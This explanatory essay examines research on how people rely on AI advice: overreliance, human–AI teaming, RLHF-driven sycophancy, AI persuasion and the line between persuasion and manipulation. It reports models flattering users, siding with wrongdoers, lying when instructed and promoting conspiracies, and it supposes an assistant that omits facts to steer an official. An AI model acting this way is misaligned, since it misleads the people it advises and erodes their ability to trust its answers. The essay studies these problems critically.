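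The video requirement is the rule aimed most directly at understanding. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, although the organisers say elsewhere that they are mainly evaluating the paper. At worst, the conference could reject a correct proof of an important theorem because its author explained it badly.

Rejecting such a proof would lose less than it seems, because the STOC call for papers requires authors to post each paper publicly before the deadline, so anyone can still use the proof. The organisers can therefore reserve the talks for people who understand their results without hiding anyone else's. This works because other experts can check a proof without its author's help. Nobody could check a ruling that way if the official couldn't explain it, and the owner could reasonably ask why he should accept it.

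A video is also a limited test of understanding. An author can use AI to prepare the slides and organise the talk, then rehearse it until it sounds fluent. That mostly tests Hills's first two abilities, following an explanation and putting it into words. Viewers can't question a recording, so they can't find out whether the author could handle a slightly different problem. The official would face a harder test at a hearing, where the owner's lawyer could change one fact about the agent and ask whether her ruling still stood.

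## How far people rely on AI advice

Before the Delaware official can defend a ruling at a hearing, she has to decide on each point whether to believe her assistant or herself. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is called overreliance, and rejecting right advice is called underreliance. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) warns that underreliance can do just as much harm, because some people hesitate to accept answers from models far more accurate than they are.

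### What good judgement about advice is worth

Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. An AI system gets 80 right, and the two make their errors independently.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 56 | 14 |
| Person wrong | 24 | 6 |

The person and the AI give the same answer to 62 questions, so the advice matters only for the other 38. If she always follows the AI, she gets 56 + 24 = 80 right. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she can expect to get half of the 38 right, for a total of 75. If she could always tell who was right, she would get 94, so good judgement about when to follow the AI can add up to 14 right answers to the 80. She can't reach 100 because they give the same wrong answer to six questions, and she has no disagreement to alert her to the mistake.

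Real people fall somewhere between these cases. When she and the AI disagree, let *p* be the share of its right answers that she accepts and *q* the share of its wrong answers that she accepts. Her score is then

56 + 24p + 14(1 − q)

If she accepts 60% of both, she gets 76. To beat 80, she has to correct more of the AI's mistakes than she introduces.

According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a user who accepts everything from an accurate system will do well, but she is merely complying with it. To rely on it appropriately, she must recognize bad advice and reject it while still accepting good advice. A researcher who counts only how often people agree with an AI system can't distinguish compliance from appropriate reliance.

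### Aversion and appreciation

Psychologists at first worried mainly that people relied too little on algorithms. Since the 1950s, researchers had found that simple statistical formulas predicted things like exam results and parole violations better than experts did, yet many people still preferred a human forecaster. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) looked for a cause in *Algorithm Aversion*. In their first study, 361 participants played business school admissions officers. Some saw a statistical model's predictions of how well 15 former students had done, followed by the true results. All participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

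In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had watched a model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than a human. The researchers think people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. For example, a driver may stop trusting a satnav that picks a slow route, even though she would excuse the same mistake in herself.

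Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found instead that people preferred advice from algorithms to advice from other people across a variety of estimation and forecasting tasks. The two findings are compatible because the aversion in the earlier studies grew once people had seen the algorithm make mistakes, so someone could prefer an algorithm's advice at first and then lose that preference.

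Whether people prefer AI advice also depends on what they are deciding. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when it seemed more capable than humans and the decision didn't seem to need tailoring to an individual. Otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. AMA's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes another meta-analysis, in which people preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow the advice, but had no clear preference when they only had to evaluate it.

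These averages may already be out of date. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed two decades of experiments and concluded that resistance to AI is changing rapidly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. Many of the older experiments also gave people a number from a formula, and people may react differently to a system that can argue with them.

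### Do people and AI do better together?

If people relied on AI appropriately, a person with an AI adviser should do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, using 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone (measured by Hedges' g), but 0.23 lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

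The outcome depended on who was stronger. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than leaving the AI alone (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate this:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
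| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

If participants judging the hotel reviews had tossed a coin each time they disagreed with the AI, they would have been right 64% of the time. Perfect judgement about when to trust the AI would have raised that to about 88%, assuming their errors and the AI's were independent. So the participants had some sense of when the AI was right, but too little to justify overriding it as often as they did. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the adviser has made a mistake. If so, people benefit least from advice on the tasks they do badly, which is where they most need it.

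AI has improved since then, and in October 2026 the same three researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* on generative AI, which produces text or images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the results included a test of AI alone. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

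AI advice usually helps people do better than they would alone. That is the relevant comparison for the official, who has to make the ruling herself, so it would be premature to conclude that people should leave decisions to AI. The experiments also measured performance on tasks that researchers could score. When a question has no answer key, nobody knows whether the official or the assistant is stronger, so nobody knows which row of the table applies to her.

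### Learning how reliable an adviser is

People might rely on an adviser more sensibly once they have some experience of it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with psychology students in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* The students first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. In the first two experiments, they got only about half right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with a language model and could change their answer after each discussion.

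The researchers had told the model which answers to argue for. In the third experiment, it argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations with some students, and for the wrong answer in all four with others. The fifth conversation was about the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model always argued for a wrong answer. The table shows how many students gave up their right answer.

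| Model's record in the first four conversations | Students who learned the right answer each time | Students who never learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, students followed a model that had been wrong every time about as readily as one that had been right every time, with no significant difference. Students' trust began high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. The researchers had expected them to trust the model only after it had proved reliable.

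Feedback helped students discount the bad adviser, but it also made them more likely to follow the good one when it was wrong. Two thirds of the students who had seen the model get everything right abandoned a correct answer on its advice, although their confidence in those answers had averaged 95%. They had learned how far to trust the adviser in general, but not how to recognise a bad piece of advice.

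The students did have some of that second skill. When the model contradicted them in the first conversation of the first two experiments, before it had any track record, they accepted its answer 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. In the worked example, those rates would give a score of 82, slightly better than always following the AI. But for those conversations the researchers had chosen questions on which the students felt sure of themselves. On questions where they felt unsure, which is when people usually ask for advice, they accepted right and wrong advice about equally often.

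In these experiments, the researchers instructed GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, to be as persuasive as possible and to lie if necessary. Ordinary assistants don't have such instructions, so the percentages may not apply to them. The finding about feedback is more reliable because the researchers assigned feedback at random. The official will never receive that kind of feedback about machine consciousness, so the right-hand column applies to her.

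### Personal advice

Many people use AI for advice about their own lives, where feedback is slow and hard to interpret. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial of such advice by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. A broadly representative sample of 2,302 UK adults each talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, then one of the most popular models. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95% returned two to three weeks later.

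Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had also received suggestions. Giving the AI model personal information about the participant reliably raised the share who followed its advice, from 73.6% to 77.7%. Instructing it to be especially safe or to give concrete advice made no clear difference. People also didn't seem more careful when more was at stake, since over 60% followed even the advice that the researchers' software rated as high-stakes.

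The advice didn't make people noticeably happier than a chat about hobbies. The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one wellbeing score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed hobbies, by 0.09. At the follow-up, the difference was 0.02, with an interval that included zero. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was equally true for advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who were ready to make changes were more likely to follow any advice and would have felt better anyway.

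This doesn't show that the advice was useless, because the trial had no group that talked to nobody, and a single conversation about back pain or a difficult boss may be too little to change a general wellbeing score. The high rate at which people followed the advice doesn't show overreliance either, since that depends on whether the advice was bad. Very little of it seems to have been dangerous. The researchers judged 0.09% of the model's messages potentially harmful, and a filter removed those before anyone saw them. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked language models' advice on wellbeing above the most popular replies on Reddit. The trial relied on people's own reports of what they had done, and it covered one model in one country.

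*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people talked to a language model about their relationships every day for five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a model with access to their earlier conversations, one given a summary of their answers to a long survey, or one given no information about them.

As the days passed, people in all three groups found the model more competent, felt closer to it, and said they were more willing to take its advice. By the end they were over 0.6 standard deviations more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. Nobody in the trial went without a chatbot, so some of these changes may have come from answering the same questions every day. The increase in willingness to take the model's advice was small, at about 0.08 standard deviations per session.

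The results of the two trials differ on personal information. In the DeepMind trial, people with a personalised model were at first less willing to take its advice, perhaps because it seemed presumptuous. To test whether personalisation made people gullible, the researchers asked participants on the last day to consider the model's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object, some of which were impossible. Those with a personalised model accepted no more of the impossible uses than other participants did.

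People's growing trust in AI advice may be a response to how pleasant the advice is, since Stanford (2026) reports that users preferred a chatbot that agreed with them. The growing trust would be reasonable if people were discovering that the advice was good.

### Moral advice

People seem warier of machines on moral questions, but much depends on whether they know the advice comes from one. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni and Fernandes (2024) asked American adults to rate moral evaluations without telling them that GPT-4 had written some. They rated GPT-4's reasoning above human reasoning on almost every measure, including trustworthiness. The researchers then asked them to identify GPT-4's evaluations, and they did better than chance, possibly because those evaluations seemed too good.

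In *A moral Turing test*, a Google DeepMind study, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) showed people justifications for moral and non-moral choices, some written by humans and some by language models. Participants guessed the source of each justification and said whether they agreed with it. Their guesses were correct more often than chance but less than 75% of the time. They were less likely to agree with a justification if they believed it came from AI, regardless of who had written it. But in especially difficult moral cases, they agreed more with the justifications written by AI than with those written by humans.

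Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias. But participants formed their own beliefs about the source, so disliking a judgement may partly have led them to attribute it to AI. Someone who finds a judgement cold, for example, may conclude that a machine wrote it. Participants also tended to disagree with justifications that weighed costs against benefits, and such language affected their guesses about the source. A participant in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) expressed the stereotype of AI as cold and calculating, calling the model "simply a soulless machine that mathematically calculates" how many people to save. Researchers would have to randomly label the same judgement as human or AI to separate the two explanations.

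People's willingness to rely on AI also depends on the role they give it. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment with 302 participants. They were more willing to have AI check whether others were following moral rules than to have it make moral decisions, often explaining that AI has no ulterior motives. For moral decisions, more of them worried that every situation is unique.

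*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) separated agreement with an adviser's decision from agreement with its reasons. The 121 participants completed a questionnaire about their values, then read three chatbots' advice on eight everyday dilemmas. Suppose a woman who puts her family first has to choose between a promotion and more time with her children. One chatbot tells her to stay at home because being present is how she cares for them. The second gives the same advice, but because a better offer may come later. The third tells her to take the promotion because the money will help her children.

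Participants most often wanted to consult the third kind of adviser, which shared their values but recommended the opposite choice. They picked it 40% of the time, about eight percentage points more often than the one that agreed with them on everything. This suggests that people don't always want an adviser that agrees with them. But they became more cautious as the chatbot's power grew, and the share who wanted none of the three rose from 12% when they were only consulting it to 38% when it would act on their behalf. Because the tasks were imaginary, these choices show what people say they want from a moral adviser, not how far they would follow one.

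A label saying that advice came from an AI could influence the official more than the argument itself. She might dismiss a sound point about the agent's interests because her AI assistant made it, then accept a weaker version from a colleague who had copied it from a chatbot.

### Which remedies work

Developers have tried to reduce overreliance by helping users understand how reliable the system is, or by making them consider the evidence for themselves. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) puts explanations and stated confidence in the first category. The second includes designs that require users to answer before seeing advice.

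In the 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explaining the AI's advice made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) suggests why. Its participants received advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. They relied on it appropriately in 61.8% of cases when it gave only a verdict, 63.9% when it also gave an explanation, and 66.9% when it added separate verdicts for each type of data it had used. The figure rose because participants followed the AI more often and it was usually right, not because they got better at telling good advice from bad. Following it every time would have raised the figure to 75%.

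An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which people relied more on both right and wrong answers when the system explained them. They were less likely to accept a wrong answer if the system cited its sources, which readers can check, or if its explanation contradicted itself.

According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), people rely less on a language model that expresses uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but". Lower reliance is useful only if the model expresses more uncertainty when it is wrong. In the 2024 meta-analysis, showing the AI's confidence didn't significantly improve results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also describes an experiment with 400 people that tested a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that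 only implied the answer. Each reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the test, but they generally didn't improve appropriate reliance. Some participants became more confident after relying on the AI inappropriately.

Making people answer first isn't enough to keep them from being misled, even though it gives them a view of their own to compare with the advice. All the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues answered and rated their confidence before they talked to the model, and many still gave up answers they had been almost certain of. Since every student did this, the experiments don't show how much it helped. In the third experiment, a hint from the model with no argument persuaded 17% of students, compared with 42% for a conversation. So an assistant that withheld its arguments might mislead people less, though they would also learn less from it.

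Feedback has the largest measured effect of these remedies. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) went back to the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had told participants the right answers. They compared the performance of people working with AI to that of whichever did better alone. The combination did worse when participants received explanations but no feedback (g = −0.31). It seemed to do better when they received both (g = 0.30), although the interval included zero. None of these studies varied feedback within a single experiment, so other differences between them could be responsible. Jones and colleagues did vary feedback within their experiments, and their results confirm both that it matters and that it has a drawback when a good adviser finally errs.

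Underreliance also has remedies. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) combined 32 experiments on such remedies and found a modest average effect of 0.23. These remedies are useful only when people trust the advice less than they should.

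Another approach is for the person and the AI to each do the parts of the work they are better at. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI had divided a task, though this was a correlation across very different studies. The official could have her assistant search for statutes, check a sample of what it finds, and weigh the agent's possible interests herself.

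## Flattery, persuasion and manipulation in AI advice

Dividing the work helps the Delaware official only if her assistant's findings don't depend on what she wants to hear. When she asked it about the agent's interests, she mentioned that she planned to suspend the agent. The assistant answered that the agent had no interests she needed to consider, which suited her plan. This may have been an honest assessment or sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

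### How training produces agreement

The human ratings that developers use in training are usually comparisons, in which people pick the better of two answers. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices and then scores the assistant's answers. In 2024, Sharma and colleagues examined a collection of such comparisons from Anthropic. They found, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's beliefs, and that training for high scores sometimes made answers less truthful.

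Even a slight preference for agreement can grow during training. Suppose a model is equally likely to agree or disagree with a user on some disputed point, and raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A standard form of this training rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. It gives

odds of agreeing afterwards = odds of agreeing before × 1.5ᵏ

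where *k* measures how much the training favours high scores over staying close to the original. If *k* is 1, the model ends up agreeing 60% of the time, just as the raters would like. If *k* is 5 it agrees 88% of the time, and if *k* is 10, 98%.

Developers can't simply penalise agreement, because users are often right. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) instead proposes only preventing RLHF from making the model agree more than it did before, while changing as little else as possible. That would stop sycophancy from increasing but leave whatever the model started with.

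*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of comparison data can solve the problem, because a choice between two answers doesn't record why the rater preferred one. This seems too pessimistic about questions with known answers, since developers can use raters who know the answers. For other questions, developers could hide the user's opinion from the raters. But the raters would still have their own opinions on questions such as machine consciousness, and the model could learn to agree with those.

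In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. Milder flattery is harder to notice, particularly when the user thinks it is deserved.

### Advice about personal conflicts

A Reddit user asked whether it had been wrong to hang rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular reply said that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. According to The Decoder, GPT-4o said it hadn't been wrong, praised the user's intention to clean up and blamed the park.

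In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a Stanford study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers had behaved badly, according to other readers. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. When the models took a clear position on a set of harmful acts, some of them deceptive or illegal, they endorsed the act 47% of the time.

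The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being someone Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a sycophantic or a critical model in eight rounds of live chat. The table shows how people with the approving adviser differed from those with the disapproving one.

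| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those with the disapproving adviser apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with the approving one. A warm tone did not change these effects. Participants trusted a reply less when the researchers labelled it as AI, but it influenced them just as much.

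People rated the flattering AI's answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest", although it was only echoing their own view.

The experiments had no neutral adviser, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore compare a flatterer with a critic, and the critic may account for some of the difference. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. That doesn't explain the results for the imagined conflicts, where most readers had sided against the person and participants still preferred the approving reply.

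The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Grossmann and Kross found that people consider other perspectives less when a problem is their own, so flattering advice tends to leave out the perspectives users are most likely to have missed.

The models in this study date from the time of GPT-4o, and there are few comparable scores for models from late 2026. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) describes the closest evidence, an audit by Princeton researchers. In November, 167 people in five US states put the same political questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with the memory feature on and twice with it off. With memory on, the answers leaned towards the user's party by 0.08 standard deviations, which was not quite statistically significant. This lean is very small, but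 a result about political questions doesn't show that ChatGPT favours users as little in personal matters, such as a quarrel with a sister.

The official can test the assistant for flattery by asking about the agent in two separate conversations, once as an official who wants to suspend it and once as the owner's lawyer. Earlier research found that models would support whichever side of a moral conflict the user presented. If the two answers contradict each other, the assistant has probably been adapting its view to the person asking. If they agree, the assistant probably isn't just flattering her, though it may still be mistaken.

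### AI against debate champions

A flatterer confirms what its user already thinks, but AI systems are also very good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with several groups of people. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic. The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. They included debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

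| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Their results didn't improve significantly. But when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. An unrestricted model wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted model. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from the amount of information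 it can supply.

The AI was also better than human canvassers at raising money. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

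Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found a very different result in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

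Both studies found that AI is persuasive when somebody spends a whole conversation on one subject. People who use a chatbot for recipes and emails may rarely raise economic policy, and a chatbot trying to persuade them covertly can't keep bringing it up without being obvious. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

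Persuasion also fades. Five to ten months after the experiments on political attitudes, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading could explain some of the gap between 1 point and 21, if participants in the open conversation gave their opinions soon afterwards.

Election campaigns have trouble getting people to talk. One Democratic firm sent over 3 million AI-powered text messages before the 2026 midterms and had about 35,000 conversations with voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. At about one conversation for every 86 messages, even if each conversation moved a voter by 13 points, the average effect would be about 0.15 points per message. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's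 attention is harder than being persuasive, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. This may be why Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees no evidence of large effects outside experiments.

However, someone who asks for advice is already attentive. The official starts the conversation, asks about the question she has to decide and reads the whole answer. Her situation is much closer to the open conversation than to eight weeks of occasional remarks. She also has to rule within two weeks, so she may act before the effect fades.

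### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

An AI can change someone's mind a lot without manipulating them. In *Just the Facts* (2026), AI models talked to people who believed conspiracy theories. Belief fell by 11.6 points when the AI supplied relevant facts and counterarguments without trying to persuade, about as much as when it did try. An AI that tried to persuade without evidence had much less effect. Many of these people apparently changed their minds because they learned something.

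Simon defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as avoiding that process by deceiving them. This distinction works for clear cases, such as an invented statistic, but many cases in advice are less clear.

Suppose the assistant gives the official four true reasons to think the agent has no interests, but leaves out the best reason to think it does. She can inspect everything the assistant wrote, but she will probably assume it covered the main points on both sides. If it omitted the other reason because it might change her mind, it has deceived her without writing anything false. The owner's lawyer could argue just as selectively for the other side and still be honest, because everyone knows he represents the owner. So whether a selection of true facts is manipulative depends on what the reader can reasonably expect from its source.

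Emotional appeals suggest that manipulation doesn't always require deception. A charity that describes one hungry child may help a donor grasp what a famine figure means, so her feelings fit the facts. If the assistant reminds the official that newspapers will blame her if the agent does more damage, that may also be true, but fear of blame has nothing to do with whether the agent has interests. The philosopher Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of what the manipulator himself considers appropriate, which covers both this case and the selective facts.

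The order of options is harder still, because something has to come first. Candidates at the top of a ballot tend to get slightly more votes, so no order is entirely neutral. An assistant might put reversible suspension first because it is the safest choice, or because the assistant predicts that she will choose whatever is at the top. She would see the same list either way. Shuffling the options could show her whether the order affects her choice, but not why the assistant chose the original order.

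A good test for manipulation is whether the person being advised would object if the adviser explained its method. They might accept "I put the safest option first" but not "I put first the option I wanted you to pick". Asking whether the method would still work once explained is too lenient, because people can know about an influence and still give in to it, as Cheng and colleagues found with replies labelled as AI.

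Both this test and Noggle's account assume that the adviser has a motive. A sycophantic model may leave out an objection only because answers without objections scored well in training. It might not count as a manipulator on Noggle's account, but it still misleads its user. Laine's test for inherited practices suggests asking instead what the process that produced the advice rewarded. The official has some protection if it rewarded accuracy and relevance, but she has reason for suspicion if it rewarded her approval, whether or not the model intends anything.

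### Why an adviser can't just ask where the line is

If the concept is so unclear, the adviser could perhaps ask people what they consider manipulative. Carlsmith thinks that a very capable system often couldn't settle the matter this way. His main reason can be set out in steps:

1. Such a system can predict how a person will respond to what it writes, far better than parents can with their children or advertisers with their customers.
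2. To ask her whether some kind of influence is acceptable, it has to describe that influence.
3. It may foresee that she will say yes to one description and no to another.
4. By choosing a description, it then also chooses her answer.
5. So it already needs a standard for describing things fairly, which is part of what it wanted to ask her about.

For example, the assistant could ask the official whether it may list the safest option first, or whether it may use the order of the list to influence her decision. Both questions might truthfully describe the same practice, but she would probably approve of it only if asked the first way. Carlsmith adds that some cases may be too complicated to explain to a person, or may arise when there is no time to ask. He thinks systematic manipulation of people by AI could be a permanent catastrophe.

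People already cope with a mild form of this problem. Patients are more willing to have an operation when they hear that 90% survive than when they hear that 10% die, so doctors learn to give both figures. An adviser could likewise show the official several descriptions of a practice and tell her whether it predicts that they will lead her to different answers. If she gives the same answer to all of them, the wording probably didn't determine it. But the adviser still chooses which descriptions to show, and a system that can predict her answers well could find a set that leads her to the one it is aiming for.

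Someone other than the adviser could write the questions, as lawyers for each side do in court. The adviser would then no longer control the wording, if the other person were independent and understood the case. People could also agree on rules in advance, such as requiring an adviser to mention the strongest objection to its recommendation. That rule would have ruled out the assistant's selective list. It would help less in unfamiliar cases, where people disagree about which objection is strongest.

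The argument also depends on its first step, which developers could try to avoid by building advisers that don't choose their words by predicting whether the user will agree. This can't fully solve the problem, because a good adviser has to predict whether the user will understand. One of Carlsmith's readers objected that a world in which AI systems faced such dilemmas would already be absurdly dangerous, which is a reason not to build systems with that much power over people. These replies show that asking is still useful for today's assistants, whose predictions are much cruder, but they don't show how to make asking reliable for the systems Carlsmith has in mind.

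### What a satisfied user shows

Developers often judge advice by asking the people who received it. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method can fail badly. In the study, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model that argued either for or against it. Both kinds of conversation substantially changed people's beliefs. Those who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and collaborative than those who heard the case against it, and reported more trust in AI.

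People also seem unable to tell when an AI is telling them falsehoods. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants were barely more likely to think an AI had lied or made things up when a larger share of its claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were linked as strongly as accurate ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

Satisfaction is evidence of good advice only if good advice satisfies people more often than bad advice does. Suppose half of an assistant's answers are good, and users are happy with 70% of the good answers and 80% of the bad ones, because the bad ones are more flattering. The chance that an answer is good, given that the user is happy with it, is

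(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.47

Her satisfaction should make an observer slightly less confident in the answer. If 80% of good answers and 40% of bad ones pleased her, the same calculation would give 0.67, so ratings can be informative. But nobody can tell from the ratings alone which figures are right.

Ratings of advice are more useful when people give them after seeing the results. A driver whose satnav sent her into a traffic jam will mark it down however polite it was. Waiting helps less with a personal quarrel, since somebody who never apologised may never learn that an apology would have saved the friendship.

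Developers can do better where they can check accuracy directly. Costello and colleagues found that telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies, and that GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Nobody can directly check the claim that the Delaware agent has no interests. The official may rate that answer highly because it was clear and courteous, or only because it let her do what she had already planned.

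## What would show that automated advice deserves trust

The Delaware official's satisfaction with an answer is weak evidence that it is good, so she needs other grounds for acting on it. Cotton-Barratt suggested proofs, audits and track records. A proof would be best, because anyone who can check it doesn't need to trust its author. But nobody has a proof about machine consciousness, so the official has to judge both the advice and how far to trust the adviser.

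### Relying on a tool and trusting an adviser

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). On her account, people who trust someone depend on that person's goodwill, so that person can betray them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours reportedly relied on his daily walk to set their clocks. If he had slept late, he would have inconvenienced them but not betrayed them, because he didn't walk for their sake.

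The official can rely on a thermometer as the neighbours relied on Kant, and she only needs to know how accurate it is. Her assistant is different because it selects what to mention, and the people who trained it had their own aims. Whether the assistant itself can have goodwill is about as hard to answer as whether the agent has interests. She can leave that question open because she depends on the developer's goodwill either way.

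Being trusted is also different from being trustworthy. Swindlers win trust easily, and in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the students who received no feedback kept following a model that had been wrong every time. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in a 2013 talk that people should therefore want more trust in the trustworthy and less in everyone else, rather than more trust overall.

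An adviser deserves the official's trust only if it is competent on her question, which is about AI agents as well as company law. It must also be honest about how confident it is, and loyal to her interest in a sound ruling even when a different answer would please her or help its developer. An adviser could have all these qualities without her knowing, so she needs signs of them that she can check from outside.

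### How a novice can choose between experts

Suppose the assistant concludes that the agent has no interests, and a professor of philosophy tells the official that it may well have some. In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a novice who can't judge such a question herself can reasonably decide which expert to believe, and he considered five kinds of evidence.

A layperson can watch two experts argue. Even if she can't judge their premises, she may notice that only one of them answers every objection. Goldman warned that a smooth debater isn't always right, and the warning matters more with AI because a language model can produce a fluent reply to any objection within seconds.

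She can also count how many other experts agree with each side, though this adds little when they share a source.

An adviser's credentials and reputation among other experts also help show whether to trust their advice. A law degree is informative because people who pass law exams can usually do ordinary legal work. Exam results are less informative about AI, since Epoch AI's tests on office tasks showed differences between models that standard benchmarks did not. The closest equivalent to a good reference for an AI system is an audit by people who have seen how its developer built it.

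Interests and biases matter as much with AI as with people. The professor may have built her career on machine consciousness. The assistant's developer may sell agents like the one in Delaware, and could lose business if the law protected those agents from their owners. The developer has most of the evidence about whether this affected the assistant.

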